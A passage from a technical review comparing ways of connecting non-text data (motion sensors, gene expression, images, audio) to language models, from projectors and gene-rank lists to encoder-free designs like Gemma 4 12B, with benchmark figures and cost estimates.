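The comparison with a projector trained from scratch also makes SEMI look more data-efficient than it is, because SEMI uses 694,000 examples in its first stage and another 78,000 for the hypernetwork, in addition to the 32 counted in the comparison. The fine-tuned shared projector is a fairer baseline, since it has the same first stage. It needed roughly 13 to 16 times as many examples as SEMI in the best cases for motion sensors and molecules. Both methods also require an already trained encoder for the new modality, and training one takes a lot of data, even if none of it has captions.

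### OneLLM: one encoder and projector for eight modalities

*OneLLM* (Han, Gong and colleagues, 2023) had shared even more components across kinds of input. It uses a single frozen image encoder, from CLIP, for images, video, audio, 3D shapes, depth maps, surface directions, motion-sensor readings and brain scans. Each kind of input first passes through its own small layer, which turns it into a sequence of vectors that CLIP's transformer can process. A shared projector with 264 million weights then condenses the encoder's output into 30 tokens for Llama 2.

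Han and colleagues trained the projector on the most plentiful data first. They began with about a billion captioned images, added video, audio and 3D shapes, and ended with the rarest modalities, including half a million motion recordings and 9,000 brain scans.

OneLLM had a CIDEr score of 24.9 on 2,000 held-out motion recordings and 115.9 on a standard image-captioning test, although the datasets differ too much for a direct comparison. Han and colleagues had no earlier system to compare the motion score with. The number of pairs can't be the only problem, since OneLLM had half a million, about 300 times as many as SEMI had for motion sensors. The captions came from narrations of videos recorded at the same time as the motion data, and motion sensors can't detect much of what a video shows. In one of the paper's examples, OneLLM correctly guessed that a person was painting wood, but it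 also mentioned a "close-up" of the wood, which no accelerometer can record.

Sharing did help some modalities. When Han and colleagues trained on images, video and audio together instead of separately, accuracy rose from 37.8% to 57.4% on questions about sounds and from 31.0% to 56.8% on questions about videos. Scores on images hardly changed. The researchers suggest that skills such as answering questions carried over between modalities. If so, some of the gain came from the language model rather than the projector.

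Initializing the projector with one trained on images helped with images and video, but not with sounds (57.4%, against 57.6% from a random start). Unfreezing CLIP's encoder raised the score on sounds to 62.1% and lowered the scores on images and video. An image encoder is therefore a usable but not ideal starting point for sound. Han and colleagues did not run these tests on motion sensors or brain scans.

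### Cell2Sentence: a cell as a list of genes

Gene expression is sparse in the second sense. Cells copy their active genes into RNA, and single-cell RNA sequencing counts the RNA molecules from each gene. This produces a list of tens of thousands of numbers per cell, most of them zero. A zero can mean that the gene was inactive or that the measurement missed its few RNA molecules.

In *Cell2Sentence*, Levine, Rizvi and colleagues (2024) turned these measurements into text by listing the names of a cell's genes from most to least active. They excluded cells with more than 2,500 counted molecules, so in their immune-cell data at least 93% of each remaining cell's 36,503 gene counts must be zero. The list omits the genes with zero counts, and a reader can recover those counts by treating every unlisted gene as zero.

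To make cells comparable, Levine and colleagues first convert the count $c$ of each gene into an expression level:

$$x = \log_{10}\left(1 + 10{,}000 \times \frac{c}{\text{total count in the cell}}\right)$$

In a cell with 2,000 counted molecules, a gene with 20 has an expression level of 2.0, a gene with 2 has a level of 1.04, and a gene with none has a level of 0. The text keeps only the order, but a gene's rank $r$ gives a good estimate of its level:

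$$x \approx a \log r + b$$

With $a$ and $b$ fitted to the dataset, this recovered 81% of the variation in the immune cells. Levine and colleagues call the loss minimal, and *Towards Applying Large Language Models to Complement Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2025) repeats that assessment.

The loss is larger in some of their models because, to save computation, they trained versions of GPT-2 on only the first 100 genes. An unlisted gene may be inactive or may rank below the top 100. *Transformer-based Single-Cell Language Model* (2024), a survey, warns that rankings can neglect weakly expressed genes. The highest-ranked genes can also be uninformative. The paper's sample prompts include several genes for ribosomes, which nearly every cell needs.

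Levine and colleagues trained their model on 273,502 immune cells, each labeled as one of 35 types, and on 37 million cells from 99 datasets with tissue labels and study abstracts. In one test, the model had to predict a label with several parts, such as the cell's type, the signaling proteins it had received and for how long, with only a few training examples for each combination. The table shows how often each method got the whole label right.

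| | Stimulated immune cells | Drug-treated cells (L1000) | Tissue samples (GTEx) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell2Sentence, GPT-2 large | 14.9% | 20.2% | 15.2% |
| Geneformer | 13.4% | 10.2% | 12.3% |
| scGPT | 4.9% | 2.6% | 0.6% |
| Nearest neighbors | 6.0% | 16.8% | 11.2% |

Geneformer and scGPT are networks trained on gene expression without text. An ordinary language model given gene lists did better than both, although its lead over Geneformer on the immune cells is within the variation between runs. scGPT separated the labels at exactly chance level on all three datasets, which suggests that its training failed and makes it a poor baseline here.

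In another test, the models received a single cell's top 100 genes and had to summarize the study the cell came from. Cell2Sentence's summaries resembled that study's abstract significantly more than the abstracts of other studies. GPT-3.5's summaries did not, even with ten worked examples. Its gene lists also left out the zeros, so removing them was not enough. Current language models are far more capable, though, and might need less training.

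### CellWhisperer: a cell as eight projected tokens

CellWhisperer applies LLaVA's approach to the same data. Schaefer, Peneder and colleagues (2025, *Multimodal learning enables chat-based exploration of single-cell data*) first had to produce the paired text. Public databases hold gene-expression profiles with sample titles, treatments and study abstracts, but this accompanying text has no consistent form. Schaefer and colleagues had a language model condense it into short descriptions, which took about 5,000 hours of processor time. This produced 1,082,413 pairs, nearly twice as many as in LLaVA-1.5's alignment stage.

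About 705,000 of the profiles measure whole tissue samples or other large groups of cells. Each of the other 377,000 is an average of about 52 single cells with identical labels. Averaging removes many zeros. For example, a gene with counts of 0, 0, 3 and 0 in four cells has a mean of 0.75.

CellWhisperer's encoder is a frozen Geneformer, trained on about 30 million single cells without text. It receives a profile's 2,048 most active genes in order, so CellWhisperer begins with nearly the same list as Cell2Sentence. *Cell-ontology guided transcriptome foundation model* (2024), which ranks genes in a similar way, removes those with zero expression to save memory. CellWhisperer then compresses its list into one vector, whereas Cell2Sentence gives the list directly to the language model.

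Schaefer and colleagues trained a small network on top of Geneformer, together with a text encoder, using CLIP's loss. A two-layer projector then turns each resulting vector of 2,048 numbers into eight tokens for Mistral 7B. As with LLaVA, they trained the projector alone on short descriptions, then trained the projector and Mistral together on 106,610 conversations, most of them written by another language model.

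In tests, CellWhisperer's encoder matched gene expression profiles to written labels that it had not been trained on as categories. Its accuracy was measured by AUROC, the probability that a cell with a given label scores higher for that label than a cell without it, so 0.5 is chance. CellWhisperer reached 0.94 on 20 common cell types, 0.91 on all 177 types in the same collection and 0.82 on 229 diseases. On cell types, it did about as well as three expression models fine-tuned for that task.

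Those scores don't involve the language model. To test the chat model, Schaefer and colleagues compared the probability it assigned to the correct answer to a question when given the right profile and when given 30 wrong ones. The right profile gave the higher probability about 90% of the time, where 50% would mean that the profile had no influence. This shows that the model uses the projected tokens, but it doesn't measure how often the model answers correctly.

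Adding the names of 50 highly expressed genes to the prompt helped slightly, and the public version of CellWhisperer includes them. CellWhisperer also assigned higher probability to the correct answers than Mistral and the much larger Llama 3.3 did when those models received only the gene names. But neither model had been trained on CellWhisperer's conversations, so its advantage may come partly from training on their style. Comparing CellWhisperer with a version of Mistral trained on the same conversations, but with only the gene names, would test the projector better.

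Compression saves computation by using eight tokens in place of a full gene list, for which Levine and colleagues allowed up to 9,200. It may also discard detail, so *Cell2Text* (2025) passes on one Geneformer vector per gene instead. Schaefer and colleagues criticize Cell2Sentence for the computation it requires but don't compare its accuracy with that of their own system, and the original papers tested the two systems on different tasks.

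Gene lists remain a common way to present cells to language models. *Scaling Large Language Models For Next-Generation Single-Cell Analysis* (2025), by Rizvi, Levine and colleagues, extended Cell2Sentence to models with up to 27 billion weights and to over 50 million cells, according to Helical's *Model Card for Cell2Sen (C2S-Scale)*. *SC-Arena* (2026), a benchmark, also presents cells as ranked gene names.

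### Were the zeros the obstacle?

The zeros were probably not the main obstacle. A ranked list easily removes them, whether the input goes to a language model or an encoder. CellWhisperer also recognized cell types in single-cell data, zeros included, even though it was trained to match text only with averaged profiles and large samples. Geneformer's earlier training on single cells may have helped.

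The lack of text was a more serious problem, and Schaefer and colleagues solved only part of it. Their million descriptions mostly record where a sample came from, and few explain what its genes were doing. The chat model sometimes invents details about the donor, such as "T cells from an 85-year-old male". They attribute this to the many donor descriptions in the training text and suggest removing those descriptions.

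## Deeper connections, joint training and models without an encoder

If the projector itself limits these systems, a richer connection should improve them considerably, even with the same training data. If the problem is that the encoder and the language model were trained separately, training them together should help. Researchers have tried both, and some have removed the encoder. Nearly all of this work is on images and sound.

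### Cross-layer injection

LLaVA-1.5 takes vectors from one layer near the end of its image encoder and puts them into the language model's input. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *From One-to-One to Many-to-Many* that this loses edges and textures, which are clearest in the encoder's early layers. Their method, cross-layer injection, takes vectors from several encoder layers and adds them to the language model's internal vectors at several depths.

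The existing projector $P$ suits only the layer it trained on, so each sampled layer $k$ gets its own small LoRA correction:

$$\hat{V}_k = P(V_k) + B_k A_k V_k$$

At each injection point, a gate controls how much of $\hat{V}_k$ to add. Two trained queries summarize the new image vectors and the language model's current vectors, and a small layer turns the two summaries into a weight $W$ between 0 and 1. At the image positions, the language model's vectors $h$ then become

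$$h' = h + W \odot \hat{V}_k$$

where $\odot$ is elementwise multiplication. With $W$ near 0, the language model continues almost as if nothing had been injected. Text positions don't change at this step.

Chen and colleagues retrained LLaVA-1.5 (7 billion weights) on its original instruction data, with and without injection, and compared the two versions on 18 benchmarks. Eleven scores rose and five fell, for an average gain of 0.9 points. The table shows the three largest gains and the results on the three tests of reading documents and charts.

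| | LLaVA-1.5 | With injection |
|---|---|---|
| OK-VQA (outside knowledge) | 41.8 | 47.0 |
| MM-Vet | 31.2 | 34.5 |
| LLaVA-in-the-Wild | 62.9 | 65.9 |
| ChartQA | 38.9 | 39.6 |
| DocVQA | 32.2 | 32.4 |
| InfoVQA | 26.8 | 26.3 |

This pattern is odd if the benefit comes from fine detail, which should matter most for reading small text. With a newer model, LLaVA-OneVision, the score on a text recognition test rose by 4.7 points, but the DocVQA score rose by only 0.3. The model's largest gain, 6.5 points, was on LLaVA-in-the-Wild, which has just 60 questions.

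The gate does seem to matter. When Chen and colleagues used fixed connections like those in Qwen3-VL instead, LLaVA-OneVision's total over the 18 benchmarks fell by 10.2 points, while gated injection raised it by 12.9. (Qwen3-VL trained on trillions of tokens, which may be enough to learn to use fixed connections.)

More training data helped far more than either. For a small LLaVA-OneVision trained on half the instruction data, injection added 4.8 points in total over nine benchmarks, while training the ordinary version on all the data added about 60. PAL, which supplies audio inside the language model, gained more from its deeper connection, so the projector may be a tighter bottleneck for sound than for images.

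### Early and late fusion

A model with a separate image encoder uses late fusion, meaning it combines images and text only after the encoder has processed the images. In early fusion, a linear layer turns raw image patches into vectors of the right width, and a single transformer processes them together with the text from its first layer.

For *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models* (2025), Shukor, Fini and colleagues trained 457 models to compare these designs and several variants. Most had between 0.3 and 4 billion weights, and training used up to several hundred billion tokens. The standard mixture was 45% captioned images, 45% documents that mix text and images, and 10% plain text. Every model started from random weights, including the image encoders in the late-fusion models.

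The researchers estimated training computation as $C = 6ND$, or six operations per weight for each token, where $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ the number of tokens. For late fusion they added the encoder's share. The prediction loss $L$ of the best models fell at almost the same rate in both designs:

$$L \propto C^{-0.049}$$

Ten times as much computation therefore lowers the loss by about 11%, with or without an encoder. Early fusion was slightly better at small sizes, trained faster and used less memory. It reached the same loss with fewer weights but more training tokens.

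Shukor and colleagues then fine-tuned models with 1.5 billion weights on LLaVA's instruction data. Early fusion averaged 47.6% on five question-answering tests, and late fusion averaged 46.8%. The largest difference was on questions about text in images, where early fusion scored 28.1% and late fusion 25.8%.

So a separate encoder is neither a handicap nor an advantage in itself. But the experiment deliberately excludes the reason for using one, that it has already been trained, as CLIP's encoder had been when LLaVA adopted it.

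In a second experiment, closer to the practical choice, Shukor and colleagues compared early-fusion models trained from scratch with ones that started from a language model already trained on over 2 trillion tokens of text. The models trained from scratch caught up on captions after fewer than 100 billion tokens, but needed up to a trillion on plain text and mixed documents. Shukor and colleagues suggest that training from scratch could be more efficient. That holds only if the language model would otherwise have to be trained too, since an existing one can be downloaded for free. Even 100 billion tokens is about 300 times the number used in LLaVA-1.5's alignment stage.

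Models can also develop some separation between modalities without being designed to. Shukor and colleagues trained early-fusion models with eight sub-networks, called experts, in each layer and a learned router that sends each token to one of them. Many experts came to handle mostly images or mostly text, especially in the first and last layers. These models had a lower loss than ordinary ones with the same number of active weights.

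### Qwen3-Omni's audio encoder

Qwen3-Omni still uses an audio encoder, but Alibaba trained a new one from scratch on far more data. According to the *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025), the encoder has about 0.6 billion weights and was trained on 20 million hours of audio with text. OpenAI trained the original Whisper, whose encoder many audio models reuse, on 680,000 hours.

About 80% of the data is Chinese and English speech, transcribed by a speech recognizer because there is too much to transcribe by hand. Another 10% is speech in other languages, and only the last 10% is for other kinds of audio understanding. Most of the training therefore rewards the encoder for conveying words, which may be part of the reason Qwen3-Omni did poorly on tone of voice. The encoder outputs 12.5 vectors per second, a quarter as many as SLAM-ASR's encoder.

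Training the encoder is only the first stage. Alibaba's speech recognizers went through the same first two stages as Qwen3-Omni, and the second, joint training on audio, images and text, used 3 trillion tokens, according to the *Qwen3-ASR Technical Report* (2026). The *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) states that Alibaba doubled the encoder's data to 40 million hours for that version, with Qwen3-ASR supplying the text. For teams with fewer resources, *Whisper-AuT* (2026) describes starting from Whisper's encoder and fine-tuning it on a similar mixture of speech and other sounds.

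### Gemma 4 12B

Google went further with the 12-billion-weight version of Gemma 4, which has no image or audio encoder. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* confirms that a single matrix converts raw image patches into vectors for the language model. Each patch is 48 by 48 pixels with three color values per pixel, or 6,912 numbers, and each vector has 3,840 numbers, so the matrix has about 26.5 million weights. The report's figure of 35 million probably includes the vectors that mark each patch's position in the image.

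The model handles audio even more simply. It cuts a recording into 40-millisecond pieces, each with 640 measurements of the sound wave, and a matrix of about 2.5 million weights maps each piece to one token. A 30-second clip, the maximum length given in Google DeepMind's model card, takes 750 tokens.

According to Google's *Gemma 4 12B the developer guide*, the model has no separate encoders because they delay the response and fragment memory. In the other Gemma 4 models, the image encoders have 150 or 550 million weights and the audio encoders have about 300 million.

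Google did not build a version of the 12-billion-weight Gemma 4 with encoders, so the closest models to compare it with are the smaller E4B, which has 4.5 billion effective weights, and 26B-A4B, which has 26 billion weights but uses only about 4 billion for each token. The table gives their scores with up to 1,120 tokens per image and, after the arrow, with up to 280.

| | E4B | 12B | 26B-A4B |
|---|---|---|---|
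| Image encoder | 150 million weights | None | 550 million weights |
| MMMU-Pro (college-level questions) | 52.6 → 51.4 | 69.1 → 67.7 | 73.8 → 73.2 |
| InfographicVQA | 70.0 → 54.8 | 88.4 → 58.7 | 89.3 → 77.8 |
| OmniDocBench (errors, lower is better) | 0.181 → 0.307 | 0.164 → 0.408 | 0.149 → 0.269 |

At full resolution, the 12B model falls between the other two, as it does on text-only tests. At low resolution, it loses nearly 30 points on InfographicVQA and makes more errors on documents than the much smaller E4B. All three models receive an image of about the same size at each setting, so the encoders apparently extract more from small print. This may be because the 12B model's matrix compresses 6,912 numbers into 3,840, which does little harm to smooth areas but can blur fine strokes.

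**Audio.** E4B translates speech nearly as well as the 12B model on the six languages other than Chinese for which the technical report gives both models' scores. On CoVoST, where higher is better, E4B averages 41.0 on those languages and the 12B model 41.5. The model card shows a wider gap, 35.5 against 38.5, but its average for the 12B model leaves out Chinese, the language on which E4B scores lowest.

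Outside tests are less favorable. *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders* (Harwath, Raj and colleagues, 2026) cites a benchmark by James Ding in which the 12B model had a word error rate of 23.9% on GigaSpeech, a collection of varied English recordings. The two smallest Gemma 4 models, which have audio encoders, had error rates of 11.8% and 11.1%. The smaller Qwen2.5-Omni, which has an audio encoder, also understood speech better in Peng and colleagues' tests.

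In a Hugging Face post, *Gemma 4 12B Unified (encoder-free audio)*, a user reported that the model stopped understanding a short audio clip once roughly 450 to 500 tokens came before it. The user did not see this problem with images on the same model or with audio on the smaller models. These tests used compressed copies of the models in unofficial software, so the fault may not lie in Google's design.

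### The language model builds its own encoder

Gemma 4 12B's audio matrix does a different job from LLaVA's projector. Turning a sound wave upside down doesn't change how it sounds, but a matrix maps the original and inverted waves to opposite vectors. A matrix therefore can't output loudness or pitch directly from the wave, and later layers have to compute them.

Rahul, Shruthi and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Linear Probing of an Encoder-free Audio-capable Language Model*, found where this happens by training linear probes on all 48 layers of Gemma 4 12B, using recordings with every speech sound labeled. Straight after the projection, a probe could predict none of the variation in pitch, but by layer 4 it could predict 93%. The F1 score for identifying which of 57 speech sounds a token contained rose from 0.04 after the projection to 0.65 at layer 11, then fell to 0.08 at the last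 layer.

Harwath and colleagues tested whether these early layers work like a separate encoder. They gave the model the same recordings with different texts and images, and found that the audio vectors hardly changed until layer 12. They then processed the image, recording and question separately up to a chosen layer and combined them from there on. On questions that require both the image and the recording, accuracy stayed near the usual 40% when they combined the inputs by layer 12, but fell to 25%, which is chance, when they combined them later. Letting modalities interact in the first quarter of the model, as early fusion is supposed to do, therefore had no measurable benefit on these questions.

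The early layers work better as encoders for some tasks than for others. With small classifiers trained on top, the first 12 layers recognized emotion about as well as HuBERT Large, a dedicated speech encoder (66.8% against 67.6%), but their word error rate in transcription was 9.6%, compared with 3.6% for HuBERT Large. On ten image tasks, the best early layer averaged 58.4, while the much smaller SigLIP 2 encoder averaged 73.6. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Gemma, because its later layers can process the input further.

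Those 12 layers contain 2.73 billion weights, though they also process images and text. Harwath and colleagues trained a network with about 7% as many weights to imitate the layers' output for audio, and this smaller network kept most of the layers' performance. The researchers conclude that encoder-free models probably spend training time relearning what an existing encoder could have supplied, and suggest starting the early layers from such an encoder's weights.

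### What each design costs

Cross-layer injection needs no additional data and raised memory use by 1.3% during inference. The other designs require far more computation, as these rough estimates for training show. The LLaVA-1.5 figure is the most computation its eight processors could have performed in 26 hours. The others use the formula $6ND$ and assume one pass through the data.

| | Training data | Operations |
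|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 1.2 million examples | 0.2 × 10²¹ |
| Early fusion, 1.5 billion weights | 300 billion tokens | 3 × 10²¹ |
| Qwen3-Omni's audio encoder alone | 20 million hours | 3 × 10²¹ |
| Inkling-Small | 45 trillion tokens | 3,000 × 10²¹ |

Inkling-Small, from Thinking Machines Lab, is the other encoder-free model that Harwath and colleagues studied. Its training total includes learning language, whereas LLaVA-1.5's excludes the earlier training of Vicuna and CLIP. Google hasn't published a token count for Gemma 4 12B, but it trained the model on 12,288 of its own TPU chips.

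Images and speech can support training on this scale because the web has billions of captioned images and speech recognizers can transcribe any recording. No such recognizer exists for gene expression or motion sensors. Even if each of CellWhisperer's million expression profiles took 2,048 tokens, one for every gene its encoder receives, they would total only about 2 billion tokens. Shukor and colleagues' models needed up to 100 billion just to catch up on captions.

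Removing the encoder would also waste the data that these fields do have. Geneformer learned from cells without text descriptions, but a model that trains only by predicting text can't, because it has no text to predict. To use those cells, it would need a second training task, such as filling in missing genes, which is how many separate encoders already learn.

Language models can already take data that people can write out as text without an encoder, with almost no extra work. Serialised tables and Cell2Sentence's gene lists enter the model through its ordinary token embeddings, so its early layers don't have to learn a new kind of input from scratch.
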